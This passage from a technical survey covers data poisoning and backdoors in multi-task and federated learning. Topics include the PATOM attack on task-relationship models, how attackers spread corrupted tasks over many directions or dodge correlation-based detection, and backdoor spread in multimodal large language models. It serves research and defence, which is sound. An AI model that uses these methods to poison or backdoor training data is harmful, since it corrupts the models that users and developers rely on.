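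Corrupting 80% of the tasks multiplies the $pr$ term by only about 2.2. The attacker can do more by raising $k^*$. Each corrupted task can add at most one direction, and ten tasks that share a direction add only one in total, so the attacker does best by giving each corrupted task its own direction. These tasks need not look unusual. With $n=150$, $p=80$ and $T=100$, a lone task's direction passes the threshold once its coefficient vector reaches a length of about 2.7, and the clean tasks' coefficient vectors in one of the simulations typically have a length of 3.7.

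The number of corrupted tasks therefore matters more than their share. With $p=80$ and $r=10$, the attacker needs 70 tasks with separate directions to fill the space and cancel the benefit of sharing. That is 70% of a hundred tasks but only 7% of a thousand. Huang and colleagues say the method can handle any $\varepsilon$ below 1. This is true of the cap, but the gain over training each task alone remains only if $\varepsilon T$ or $r_{out}$ is well below $p$.

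The proof also assumes that the noise and the inputs have no heavy tails, that the inputs vary in every direction, and that the clean tasks together use all $r$ shared directions strongly enough to clear the threshold. A direction that only one clean task uses might well fall below the threshold, and that task would then have to rely on the last step.

### Methods that fix the number of directions

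Tian, Gu and Feng earlier proposed two methods that assume $r$ is known, and they also give a way to estimate it. Penalized joint training applies soft sharing to the encoders only. Their spectral method fits each task alone, as Huang's does, but then clips the longest coefficient vectors to a chosen length and keeps exactly $r$ directions. In the ten-task example, clipping shortens $(0,4)$ to $(0,1)$, whose singular value is 0.32, and the representation still comes from the clean tasks. Both methods end with the same kind of capped last step.

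| Method | Share of corrupted tasks allowed | Error term that grows with the poison |
|---|---|---|
| Penalized joint training (Tian, Gu and Feng) | $c/r^{3/2}$ | $\varepsilon r^{3/2}\sqrt{p/n}$ |
| Clipping and $r$ directions (Tian, Gu and Feng) | $c/r$ | $\sqrt{\varepsilon r}$ |
| All directions above a threshold (Huang and colleagues) | any share below 1 | $\sqrt{k^*/n}$ |

The table is for clean tasks with coefficients of length about 1, and $c$ is a small constant that the proofs don't specify. With $r=10$, penalized joint training tolerates corruption in at most $c$ times 3.2% of the tasks, and the clipping method in at most $c$ times 10%. The clipping method's poison term doesn't contain $n$, so the proof doesn't show that more data per task would shrink it. Tian, Gu and Feng also prove that no method can reduce the worst-case effect of the poison below the order of $\varepsilon r/\sqrt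 n$, but they leave open whether any method reaches that limit.

In their simulations, with only two of a hundred tasks corrupted, ordinary joint training with one shared encoder and a head per task did no better on the clean tasks than training each task alone. Neither did any other existing method they tried, but their own two methods kept an advantage. Capture probably explains much of this. In one of their settings, the representation had five directions, and the 98 clean tasks together put a weight of about 131 on each, in the same units as the weight of 9 from the nine tasks in the example. A single corrupted task had a weight of about 300, so it could take over a direction by itself.

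Huang and colleagues corrupted a much larger share of the tasks, up to 80%. The corrupted coefficients were about ten times as large as the clean ones and lay in ten directions of their own. Averaged over 100 repetitions, their method's error on the worst clean task stayed below that of training alone at every share from 0 to 80%. The clipping method only matched training alone, even though they gave it the true values of $r$ and $\varepsilon$, which a developer would rarely know. Without its last step, it became much worse than training alone from about 10% corruption. Removing the last step from their own method barely changed its error, so its advantage came from the extra directions.

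Clipping could do harm when the corrupted tasks had small coefficients. In another simulation, their coefficients were about a tenth as large as the clean ones, too small to distort anything. But once more than half of the tasks were corrupted, the clipping length fell within the range of their short coefficient vectors. The method then shortened every clean task's vector to that length, which caused all of the damage.

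In the hardest test, the corrupted tasks could spread over 65 of the 80 dimensions. The method of Huang and colleagues still beat training each task alone, but its advantage shrank as the share of corrupted tasks rose, much as $k^*$ predicts. But the corrupted tasks in these simulations were all regression problems with randomly chosen coefficients. An attacker can compute the most damaging data for a particular model, as Zhao and colleagues did for models that learn the relationships between tasks.

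### Poison that looks like ordinary variation

With soft sharing around a common centre, the error from poisoned tasks can grow with the number of parameters. Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, study tasks whose true parameters, $d$ per task, lie near one another but not necessarily in a shared subspace. Fewer than half of the tasks are corrupted. They prove that poisoning can cause an error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/n}$ in Duan and Wang's penalty method, in several related penalty methods, and in methods that score tasks and discard the outliers. The lower bound is $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$, which is a hundred times smaller when $d$ is 10,000.

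The gap comes from how noise behaves in many dimensions. Noise alone moves an honest task's estimate about $\sqrt{d/n}$ from the truth, so a corrupted task's estimate can be just as far away without standing out. The honest errors point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, but if all the corrupted tasks shift the same way, their errors add up and move the centre by about $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/n}$.

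No single corrupted task stands out, but the shift that the corrupted tasks share is detectable. The honest estimates have a variance of about $1/n$ along any one direction, and the coordinated shift adds roughly $\varepsilon d/n$. Tian, Li and Avella Medina base a training method on filtering, which detects this excess variance and gives less weight to the tasks responsible. The method's error is close to the lower bound under a broad range of conditions. This suggests that developers who inspect tasks one at a time may miss poison that they could detect by examining the tasks together.

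### Corrupted sources and corrupted examples

An attacker who controls one tenth of the data may control every example from one tenth of the contributors, or one tenth of the examples in a single pool. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, prove that these two cases can be very different. They consider $N$ sources with $m$ examples each, where all clean sources draw their examples from the same distribution. If the attacker corrupts fewer than half of the sources, there is a learning method whose error approaches the best achievable as $m$ grows.

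No such method exists when the attacker can alter a share $\alpha$ of the examples in one dataset. For two-class problems that a perfect classifier could solve, Bshouty and colleagues showed that no method can get its error below $2\alpha$ more than half the time, however large the dataset. If 10% of the examples are corrupted, that limit is 20%. Kearns and Li found a limit of $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, or about 11% when $\alpha$ is 10%, for an attacker who can alter each example with probability $\alpha$.

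The method of Konstantinov and colleagues compares the sources in pairs. For two sources, it finds the largest difference between the average losses that any one classifier has on them. It trusts a source that is close to at least half of the others. Since most sources are clean, any trusted source must be close to at least one clean source, and training on it can do little harm even if it is corrupted. With $k$ clean sources the excess error is, up to constants and logarithms,

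$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{km}}+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt m}$$

For 100 sources of 1,000 examples, ten of them corrupted, this comes to 0.0065, while a clean source on its own would have 0.032. Honest contributors therefore gain from pooling their data even with some attackers among them. (The calculation ignores computing time, and checking every possible classifier would be hopeless for a neural network.)

The protection depends on knowing which examples came from the same source. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that if a developer trains on all the sources merged together, an attacker who controls a tenth of them can, with a probability above 5%, cause an error of more than 1.4%, however much data there is. A developer who shuffles many contributors' examples into one file therefore loses this protection. Adding contributors doesn't solve the problem either, because the unavoidable error is of order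 $\alpha/m$ and doesn't fall as the number of sources $N$ grows.

A multi-task model is a harder case because its clean tasks differ, so a task that disagrees with the rest may also be clean. In *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?*, Qiao (2018) studies an intermediate case, where users have different kinds of inputs but one rule gives the correct label for all of them. He proves that no method can guarantee a single classifier that works for every honest user, even with unlimited data. For example, if only two users ever see a certain input and they label it differently, no one can tell from the data which of them is lying.

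Separate classifiers solve the problem, because each of the two users gets one that agrees with their own labels, and the liar's false labels affect only the liar's classifier. Qiao shows that the users can still learn from one another. With 100 users, five of them adversarial, the total data requirement is roughly ten times that of a single user (constants aside), compared with a hundred times if everybody learned alone. His method searches through subsets of users and takes exponential time, so it shows only that such learning is possible. The heads of a multi-task model offer a similar solution. A prompted language model can use it only if the prompt shows which task or user an input belongs to.

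### Nonlinear encoders

Tian, Gu and Feng's results extend to logistic regression and to outputs that are an always rising or always falling function of the weighted sum, but the encoder stays linear. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) allows a nonlinear encoder. In its setting, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, keep their data to themselves. Each client fits its own linear head and sends a server its gradient for the shared encoder. Fewer than half of the clients are adversarial, and these may send anything.

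The server combines the gradients with a robust rule, such as taking the median of each coordinate. The distance between the result and the honest clients' average depends on how much the honest gradients vary, because malicious gradients are harder to distinguish when honest ones vary more. If all clients share one complete model, this variation persists because their problems differ. If each client has its own head, the variation shrinks as the encoder improves and the clients gather more data. Toso and colleagues obtain an error bound with no permanent term for differences between clients.

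The proof assumes that one encoder suits all honest clients, that every client fits its head exactly and draws fresh data in each round, and that the loss is well behaved near the correct encoder. Deep networks meet these conditions loosely at best, although *Byzantine Resilient Federated Multi-Task Representation Learning* (2025) reports good results for a similar design on image datasets. The guarantee doesn't cover ordinary joint training, which adds up the tasks' gradients without a robust rule.

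### A trigger in the linear model

The linear bounds on coefficient errors don't rule out backdoors. Their proofs assume that the clean tasks' inputs vary in every direction, but those tasks' training data never vary in the direction of the trigger, so the bounds don't apply. If every coefficient of a clean task were nearly right, a small pattern in the input couldn't change the task's output by much.

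Suppose each input in the ten-task example has a third number, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. In the nine clean tasks the correct output is $x_1$, and the trigger never occurs. The attacker's task is the same except that the output rises by 5 when the trigger is present, so its coefficients are $(1,0,5)$. A one-dimensional representation can fit all ten tasks perfectly, and apart from rescaling there is only one way to do it. The shared feature has to be

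$$x_1+5x_3$$

with the same head for every task. All nine clean tasks then add 5 to their output whenever the trigger appears, although they remain perfectly accurate on clean inputs.

With two shared features, the encoder can store $x_1$ and $x_3$ separately. A clean task's head then has a weight on $x_3$ that its own training data never change, because $x_3$ is always zero there. The backdoor doesn't spread to that task if the weight starts at zero, but if the weight starts at a random value, the task's response to the trigger is also random. Deep networks have far more than two shared features, but joint training doesn't guarantee that they store the trigger separately from the features that clean tasks use.

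## Attacks computed for linear and federated multi-task models

In 2018, Zhao and colleagues published the first study of poisoning in multi-task learning. For a family of linear models, they computed which data an attacker would insert and how much damage it would do on a real problem. A worst-case bound covers every possible attack but doesn't specify either of these. The models are simple enough to yield an explicit formula for how strongly a poisoned example in one task affects another.

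### A model that learns how its tasks are related

The model they attacked, a design by Zhang and Yeung, has no shared encoder. Each task $i$ has its own list of weights $w_i$ and predicts $w_i^\top x$. The tasks influence one another through a matrix $\Omega$, with one row and one column per task, which training estimates along with the weights. A large positive entry $\Omega_{12}$ means that tasks 1 and 2 should have similar weights. A negative entry means that their weights should point in opposite directions, and an entry near zero means that the tasks have little to do with each other. With the tasks' weights as the columns of a matrix $W$, training minimizes

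$$\sum_i \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_j \ell\big(w_i^\top x_{ij},\,y_{ij}\big)+\frac{\lambda_1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(WW^\top\big)+\frac{\lambda_2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(W\Omega^{-1}W^\top\big)$$

The first term adds up the tasks' average losses, the second keeps the weights small, and the third penalizes weights that don't fit the relationships in $\Omega$. $\Omega$ must be a covariance matrix whose diagonal entries add up to one.

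Training alternates between fitting $W$ with $\Omega$ fixed and updating $\Omega$ with $W$ fixed. For the second step there is a known solution, which Li, Abbas and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Byzantine Resilient Distributed Multi-Task Learning*, quote as

$$\Omega=\frac{(W^\top W)^{1/2}}{\mathrm{tr}\big((W^\top W)^{1/2}\big)}$$

When two tasks have weight vectors of equal length, both diagonal entries are 0.5. The off-diagonal entry is 0.5 if the vectors are identical, about 0.4 if they are 13 degrees apart, and 0.05 if they are 79 degrees apart. Tasks must therefore be very similar for the model to link them strongly.

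### Searching for the most harmful data

The attacker picks a set of target tasks and a set of attacking tasks, and may add examples to the attacking tasks only. Zhao and colleagues write the attacker's problem on two levels:

$$\max_{\text{injected data}}\ \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{targets}} L(D_t,\,w_t)\qquad\text{where } W,\Omega \text{ result from training on clean and injected data}$$

Here $L(D_t,w_t)$ is the loss on the target's clean training data. The attacker solves the outer level, and the developer, unaware of the attack, solves the inner level by training as usual. The problem is hard because every change to the injected data changes the trained model.

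The PATOM algorithm starts from random injected points. It trains the model, uses a sample of the targets' examples to calculate how a small shift in each injected point would raise the loss, shifts the points' inputs that way while keeping their labels fixed, and trains again. After each step, PATOM shortens any point longer than the longest one in the clean data to that maximum length, so the poison has the same scale as the real examples. In the experiments, the search converged in fewer than ten rounds. It can only find a local optimum, but different random starts ended at very similar values.

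### How a poisoned point reaches another task

To compute those shifts, Zhao and colleagues needed to know how the weights of one task depend on the data of another. With $\Omega$ fixed, setting the derivative of the training objective to zero gives

$$W\big(\lambda_1 I+\lambda_2\Omega^{-1}\big)=\sum_i\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,x_{ij}\Big)e_i^\top$$

The inner sum runs over all of task $i$'s training points, clean and injected, and $e_i$ is a column with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The number $\alpha_{ij}$ is a dual variable, which measures how hard a point pulls on the model. For the squared loss it is twice the point's prediction error divided by the number of points in its task, so a point that the model fits perfectly doesn't pull at all. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the bracket on the left gives the weights of any task $p$:

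$$w_p=\sum_i \Phi_{ip}\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,x_{ij},\qquad \Phi=\Omega\,(\lambda_1\Omega+\lambda_2 I)^{-1}$$

Each task's weights are thus a combination of all tasks' training points. A training point from task $i$ is multiplied by $\Phi_{ii}$ in task $i$'s weights and by $\Phi_{ip}$ in task $p$'s weights.

Take two tasks with $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=0.1$, the values in some of the experiments. If the tasks are closely related, then

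$$\Omega=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.4\\0.4&0.5\end{pmatrix}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\Phi\approx\begin{pmatrix}2.82&1.91\\1.91&2.82\end{pmatrix}$$

and a point has about 68% as much weight in the other task as in its own. With 0.05 off the diagonal instead of 0.4, the entries of $\Phi$ are about 3.33 and 0.22, and the share falls to about 7%. With $-0.4$ it is $-68\%$, so the point pushes the other task the opposite way.

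These percentages overstate the spread because they hold the dual variables fixed. When poison from task 1 shifts task 2's weights, the errors on task 2's own points grow, and those points pull the weights back more strongly. Suppose that each task has a single weight and every input equals 1, so that each task just estimates its average label. If poison raises task 1's average label by 1, and $\Omega$ stays as above, task 1's weight rises by 0.77 and task 2's by 0.13, which is 17% as much rather than 68%. For the weakly related pair, the share is about 1% rather than 7%. This correction comes only from task 2's own data, so the share climbs back to 68% in any direction where task 2's inputs are all close to zero.

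PATOM makes the same simplification. For a target example $(x_q,y_q)$ in task $p$ and squared loss, it computes the gradient for an injected point in task $i$ as

$$2\,\big(w_p^\top x_q-y_q\big)\,\alpha_{ij}\,\Phi_{ip}\,x_q$$

The entry $\Phi_{ip}$ determines both how far the injected point moves and how much of that movement reaches the target, so the effect of one step is proportional to $\Phi_{ip}^2$. A negative relationship is therefore as useful to the attacker as a positive one of the same strength, and a weak relationship is much less useful. For the same step size and dual variable, one step moves the target's weights about 74 times as far in the closely related pair as in the weakly related pair, at least until the injected point reaches its maximum length.

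### Robot arms, landmines and digits

Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets. Sarcos records the joint positions, speeds and accelerations of a robot arm, and each of its seven tasks is to predict the torque at one joint. Each of Landmine's 29 tasks is to tell mines from clutter in radar images of a different minefield. They also made ten tasks from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each task is to tell one digit from the rest, with 300 examples of that digit and 300 of other digits.

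For each dataset, they made four random splits of the tasks into two halves, one of which was the target. In the direct attack they poisoned the target half, and in the indirect attack they poisoned the other half and measured the damage to the targets. As a baseline, they also injected random points into each half.

Direct attacks did the most harm at any given budget. On Sarcos, injecting points equal to 30% of each attacked task's clean data raised the average error on the target tasks by about half. Indirect attacks did less harm, but clearly more than random points injected into the same tasks. The size of their effect depended on how the tasks were divided. In one division of the Sarcos tasks, the indirect attack did more damage than random points placed directly in the target tasks, and in another it did less.

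On MNIST the indirect attack had almost no effect. A few hundred examples are enough to learn a good classifier for one digit, so each task gained little from the others and the learned relationships between them were weak. Poison could spread between tasks only through those relationships.

The experiments may understate what an attacker with fake accounts could do. Zhao and colleagues point out that such an attacker can supply any number of examples, but their indirect attacks added poison to tasks that also had honest data. When the amount of poison equals 30% of the clean data, it makes up only 23% of an attacked task's examples, whereas it would make up all of the examples in a fake account. Adding more examples to a single fake account wouldn't help much, because the objective averages the loss within each task, so a task with a million false ratings counts no more than a task with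 ten. The attacker needs many accounts, and each has to resemble the real users closely enough for the model to relate them.

### Reversed relationships and a clue for detection

Zhao and colleagues then examined how hybrid attacks with 30% injected data changed $\Omega$. The correlation between tasks 2 and 3 was $-0.99$ on clean Sarcos data and $+0.99$ after an attack that injected data into tasks 2 to 5. In a two-task model with the settings above, a reversal of that size would change a point's share in the other task from $-98\%$ to $+98\%$. Even clean examples from one task would then pull the other in the wrong direction. However, the attacker had poisoned both tasks directly, so the reversal isn't evidence that poison in one task can reverse the relationship between two clean ones.

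On both Sarcos and Landmine, the attacked tasks usually became strongly and positively correlated with one another, unlike the other tasks. One likely reason is that PATOM moves all the injected points in directions set by the same target examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest using this pattern to detect attacks. A developer could look for groups of strongly correlated tasks and have people check their data. If one task turns out to be malicious, the developer could next check the tasks most correlated with it.

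This could save a lot of inspection, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test it as a defence. Honest tasks can also be closely correlated, and the model is designed to find them. An attacker who expected the check could also add a penalty for correlation to the search, though the attack would then do somewhat less damage. Their other proposal is to keep the helpful relationships while weakening the harmful ones, but they don't say how a developer would tell them apart.

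### Tasks on separate devices

In federated learning, many phones or institutions train together without sharing their raw data. In 2020, Sun and colleagues adapted the attack to a federated version of the relationship model, in which each device is a task. The devices fit their own weights, and a server can update the relationship matrix because that step doesn't need the data. The attack had to work within this division. At each step, every device adjusts its dual variables using the data it holds, and the injected points then move by an amount proportional to the relationship matrix entry that links the attacking device to the target.

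Sun and colleagues used endoscopy images divided among six simulated clinics, movement data from 30 phone users, the 29 minefields, and biomedical measurements from 42 Parkinson's patients. Half of the devices were targets. The attacker injected data equal to 20% of the clean data on each attacked device, and each figure is an average over ten runs.

| Error on the target tasks | No attack | Random indirect | Indirect | Hybrid | Direct |
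|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy (% wrong) | 6.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 16.2 | 28.6 |
| Human activity (% wrong) | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 17.8 | 29.4 |
| Landmine (% wrong) | 5.7 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 13.6 |
| Parkinson's, total score (root mean squared error) | 6.3 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 22.0 | 44.9 |
| Parkinson's, motor score (root mean squared error) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 17.0 | 33.0 |

Direct attacks did severe damage, and indirect attacks did between 2% and 22% as much. The proportion was highest on Landmine, and Sun and colleagues attribute this to the strong correlations between its attacking and target tasks. Landmine is also the only dataset where the indirect damage was clearly greater than chance would explain, with error rising by 1.7 points, more than three times the standard error of the difference. The rise was smaller than its standard error on the endoscopy images and about equal to it on the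 activity data.

The hybrid attack poisoned a random half of all devices, so on average half of the targets received poison. It did between 41% and 57% as much damage as the direct attack. This is roughly what we would expect if the poison harmed only the devices that held it, so combining the two routes doesn't seem to have caused any extra damage.

### How much the attacker has to know

In both studies the attacker knows the model, its settings and the training data of every task, including the targets. Zhao and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should be secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They add that real attackers might learn about a model from an insider or by sending it queries. That may be plausible for a recommender system's settings, but much less so for the private ratings of the users under attack.

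The indirect attack gains more from this knowledge on some datasets than on others. On Landmine, random data points in the attacking tasks raised the targets' error by 0.05 points, while optimized ones raised it by 1.7. On the human activity data and the Parkinson's motor scores, random data points did about a third as much damage as optimized ones. An attacker with partial knowledge would presumably do more damage than random data points and less than optimized ones, but neither study tested this.

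The developer does nothing to resist the attack. The simplest defence would be to force the off-diagonal entries of $\Omega$ to zero. This makes $\Phi$ diagonal and stops the spread completely, but it also stops all sharing between tasks. Capping the entries instead would limit the spread while allowing some sharing, and a developer could use the formula for $\Phi$ to calculate how much influence each cap allows.

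The models are also linear. Wang (2025), in *Attack Strategies and Robustness Certification in Decentralized FMTL Systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Zurich, tried to extend the federated attack to deep networks. The poisoned client alters its training images to raise its own loss, then trains on them. On an image dataset, the client's loss rose by 46%, but the two other clients with the same task improved a little. This may be because training on images altered in this way, with their correct labels, is also a standard method for making networks more robust. Stronger settings made training collapse, so the test provides little evidence about whether the attack on linear models works on deep ones.

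### One poisoned client among six

Wang also tried six other attacks on the same system, which has no central server. Six clients each train a network and keep its last layers private. Three clients have one task, such as recognizing animals, and three have another, such as recognizing vehicles. Clients with the same task average their shared layers, and a further step combines the two groups while limiting conflict between their updates. Wang always poisoned a single client.

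When that client trained on randomly flipped labels, its own F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, fell from 0.77 to 0.05. The other five clients' scores changed by about 2% or less, some up and some down. Wang ran each attack only once, so changes of this size could easily be chance. Changing one kind of label, or pasting a mosaic patch onto the images, was similarly contained. (Wang measured the mosaic attack by its effect on ordinary performance and didn't report an attack success rate, so a hidden response to the patch could have spread unnoticed.)

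Part of the reason is dilution, since the poisoned client was one of three in its group. The type of poison may matter too. Wrong labels don't change the pictures, and a client trained to label smiling faces as unsmiling still needs features that distinguish the two, so its private layers can absorb most of the error.

Attacks on the updates spread further. When the poisoned client reversed the direction of its updates, the F1 scores of the other two animal-recognition clients fell by about 9%. When it multiplied its updates by five, those scores fell by 6 to 7%. In both cases the vehicle clients were nearly unaffected. Wang caused system-wide damage only by tampering with the step that combines the two groups, which an attacker who can only supply training data cannot access. Doubling that step's output cut F1 by about 26% on animals and 20% on vehicles.

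### Choosing which neighbours to trust

Wang tested no defences, but researchers have tried several in systems where every participant has its own task. In one common design, each agent mixes its own model with its neighbours' models and gives more weight to those with similar parameters. Li and colleagues describe how an attacker can exploit this. The weight of a neighbour is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\lVert \tilde\theta-\theta_{neighbour}\rVert^2}$$

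where $\tilde\theta$ is the agent's best guess at its ideal model. Suppose the agent's own current model is at a distance of 0.1 from that guess and a malicious neighbour sends one at a distance of 0.01. The neighbour's model then gets a hundred times the weight, or 99% of the total if there is nobody else. By repeating this with slightly shifted models, the attacker can lead the agent wherever it likes.

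Li and colleagues weight neighbours' models by performance instead of similarity. Each agent tests its neighbours' models on its own data, discards any with a higher loss than its own model, and averages the rest with weights inversely proportional to their losses. For convex losses, the loss of an average of models is never more than the average of their losses, so if every model included is at least as good as the agent's own, the result is too. Li and colleagues prove that cooperation is therefore never worse in expectation than learning alone, even if all the neighbours are malicious. The single-task fallback in the estimators for linear representations gives similar protection.

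The rule also did best in three experiments, including one with small convolutional networks, which the proof doesn't cover. But the malicious agents there sent random numbers, which are easy to recognize as bad models. The guarantee assumes that an agent knows its neighbours' true losses, but an agent with little data can only estimate them roughly. A backdoored model would probably pass the check, because its loss on clean data is normal.

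### Medians and Krum for a shared encoder

When clients share an encoder but keep private heads, the server can combine their encoders with a rule that resists outliers instead of a plain average. *Byzantine Resilient Federated Multi-Task Representation Learning* compares two such rules. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the submitted encoders. Krum picks the submission closest to its nearest neighbours, which requires knowing how many clients are malicious. The first three rows below are for photographs and the last is for handwritten characters.

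| Average accuracy, % | No attack | Plain average | Geometric median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clients, 20 malicious, 2 classes each | 87.7 | 52.1 | 72.9 | 80.3 |
| 100 clients, 20 malicious, 5 classes each | 80.2 | 32.7 | 58.6 | 61.8 |
| 1,000 clients, 100 malicious, 2 classes each | 80.8 | 58.2 | 75.9 | 72.8 |
| 150 clients, 50 malicious, 3 classes each | 76.6 | 35.3 | 55.3 | 54.1 |

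Krum and the median each recovered between 45% and 79% of the lost accuracy in every setting. Krum did better with 100 clients, and the median did better with more. The damage also reached clients who joined later and trained only a new head on the finished encoder, and both rules reduced it for them too.

The malicious clients in this study added random noise to their encoders. Both rules respond to distance, and noise makes a submission unusually distant from the others. A client that trains honestly on poisoned data submits an encoder of ordinary size that differs from the rest in a less random way, so the gains in the table may not carry over to data poisoning.

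### When a plain average is safer

Robust rules can do worse than a plain weighted average when the attack uses wrong labels. In *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one digit classifier across ten agents, each with examples of only one digit. One agent reversed its labels, for example calling a 2 a 7. The agents could exchange models only with their neighbours in a network. In a fan-shaped network, the weighted average beat all five robust rules they tried, although the robust rules still performed well in a differently connected network.

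The agents were so different that honest models looked like outliers. If only one agent has 7s in its training data, a rule that drops unusual models may discard everything the network has learned about 7s. Peng and colleagues draw on an earlier proof that, for this kind of classifier, the disturbance from false labels at each step is bounded, and that when agents are very different it is about as large as the honest differences between them. Averaging that disturbance with nine honest contributions dilutes it. A client that multiplies its updates by a large factor can cause a disturbance with no such bound, and a plain average would fail against it.

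The shape of the network matters because a robust rule uses only the models in an agent's neighbourhood. In a network of ten agents, one poisoned agent supplies a third of the models available to an honest agent with only one other neighbour. For two of the five rules, the error bound grows without limit as the poisoned share of a neighbourhood approaches one third. The plain average depends instead on the poisoned share of the whole network.

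Peng and colleagues' agents share one complete model, with no private heads. Toso and colleagues' analysis implies that private heads should make robust rules more useful. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing plain and robust averaging of a shared encoder when the attacker can corrupt only the training examples of some tasks.

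## Deep networks trained on a poisoned task and clean tasks together

Deep networks have no equivalent of $\Phi$, the matrix that shows how strongly one task's data affect another task in the linear model. But we can calculate how a single training step on task A affects task B.

### One step of training

Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the two tasks' losses with respect to the shared parameters. A step of size $\eta$ on task A moves those parameters by $-\eta g_A$. To see what this does to task B, we can use a Taylor expansion of B's loss, the same tool that He, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks*, use to set task weights:

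$$L_B(\theta_{sh}-\eta g_A)\approx L_B(\theta_{sh})-\eta\, g_A\cdot g_B$$

The error in this approximation shrinks with the square of the step size $\eta$. When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the dot product $g_A\cdot g_B$ is positive and training on A also helps B.

Suppose there are two shared parameters, the step size is 0.1 and B's gradient is $(1,0)$. If A's gradient is $(0.6,0.8)$, the dot product is 0.6 and B's loss falls by 0.06. If poison changes A's gradient to $(-0.6,0.8)$, B's loss rises by 0.06.

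In joint training, B's own gradient is part of the same step and lowers B's loss by 0.1. In total, B's loss falls by 0.16 with clean data and by 0.04 with poisoned data, so B still improves, but only a quarter as fast. Poisoning does lasting damage to B's training loss only if the tasks conflict in a way that training can't resolve. If the network is large enough to fit both tasks' data, both gradients can shrink to nearly zero and the conflict disappears, although the features may still be worse for new inputs.

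### Why backdoors may escape correction

Suppose the model also has a third shared parameter that affects the output only when the trigger is present. B's data contain no triggers, so B's gradient is $(1,0,0)$. If A's poisoned gradient is $(0.6,0.8,0.5)$, the dot product is still 0.6. B's loss on clean data therefore falls just as it did before the attack, while the third parameter keeps changing.

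This is an inference from the equations, and real networks may not separate triggers from other features so neatly. If it holds, experiments should find that B's accuracy on clean inputs stays normal and that more training on clean data does little to remove the backdoor.

The argument fails if the tasks use the same inputs. In many image datasets every photo has a label for each task. If an attacker puts a trigger on a photo and falsifies only its label for task A, task B trains on the triggered photo with a correct label, and so learns to ignore the trigger. (An attacker who wants to confine a backdoor to one task can add such correction data deliberately.)

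### Random wrong labels

In *How Does Heterogeneous Label Noise Impact Generalization in Neural Nets?*, Khanal and Kanan (2021) measured how wrong labels in one task affect another. They split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into two tasks of 50 classes each. A shared image network, ResNet18 at double its usual width, had one head for each task. They replaced some of the second task's labels with random other labels from the same task, testing 12 levels of corruption on three different splits of the classes.

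The first task, which kept its original labels, reached 75.63% accuracy when trained alone and 79.50% when trained with a clean partner. This gain of 3.87 points gradually disappeared as the partner's labels got worse. When all of the partner's labels were corrupted, the partner's accuracy was close to zero, but the clean task did about as well as when trained alone. Khanal and Kanan conclude that the wrong labels removed the benefit of sharing without causing further harm.

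The robust estimators for linear models need a special last step to guarantee this, but here it happened in ordinary joint training. A likely reason is that random labels don't push the shared parameters in any consistent direction. In a network with millions of shared parameters, two unrelated gradients are nearly at right angles, so their dot product is close to zero.

The result may understate the harm that deliberate attacks can do. Khanal and Kanan saved the version of each model that had the lowest validation loss on the clean task, so damage that appeared late in training wouldn't show in their results. An attacker also doesn't have to choose labels at random. The worst labels for the clean task would probably be ones that the network can fit only with features that the clean task can't use.

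### Poison in models that handle images and text

*Characterizing Cross-Contamination on Multitask Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tests how poison spreads between tasks in three vision-language models (OFA, Llama Vision 3.2 and Qwen2 Visual). Cross-contamination here means that poison in some tasks indirectly affects another. The researchers tried both label flipping and backdoors on tasks that involved text, images and video, and varied the dataset size, poison budget and training length.

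They found that poison can spread to unrelated tasks while the model's overall performance stays intact. This fits the first prediction about backdoors. The attack's visibility depended on the type of poison, the targeted task and the model.

The paper's abstract reports an attack effectiveness above 99% with "just 5% of poison", but this is weak evidence about spread because the abstract doesn't tie the figure to a particular task or specify what the 5% is a share of. The finding that poison reached unrelated tasks is more informative.

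To the researchers' surprise, training for more epochs, or passes through the data, didn't always make the poison spread further. One possible explanation is that the model first learns the pattern in the poisoned data as a general rule, and later learns that it applies only to the poisoned task. If so, stopping early could sometimes leave more spread than training for longer. But the fit to the clean tasks also changes with every epoch, so other explanations are possible.

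The choice of generation strategy, the rule by which a model picks its next word, changed the attack success rate by more than 70% (presumably percentage points). Such a gap could arise if, for example, the attacker's planted answer has ten words and the poisoned model gives each of them a probability of 85%. The model would produce the whole answer every time if it always picked the most probable word, but only $0.85^{10}$, or about 20%, of the time if it used the same parameters and drew each word at random according to the probabilities. A test for spread that uses one strategy may therefore be weak evidence about a product that uses another.

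### Backdoors that stay in one task or reach all of them

Whether a backdoor spreads can also depend on how the attacker designs it. In *Context is the Key*, Abad, Picek and colleagues (2024) attacked vision transformers (a type of image network) that infer their task from an example. The input is a four-cell grid containing an example picture, the same picture after processing, a new picture and a blank space. If the example shows a noisy photo next to a clean version, the model fills the blank with a cleaned version of the new photo. The model uses the same parameters for every task.

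Abad and colleagues put a trigger in the new picture and replaced the correct output with one of their choosing. One version of the attack targeted a single task and worsened its performance by up to 89.90%, while the other tasks still worked even when the trigger was present. Another version targeted every task, including tasks the model had never trained on, and made performance up to 13 times worse. As few as 121 poisoned examples, or 0.06% of a training set of 191,000, were enough.

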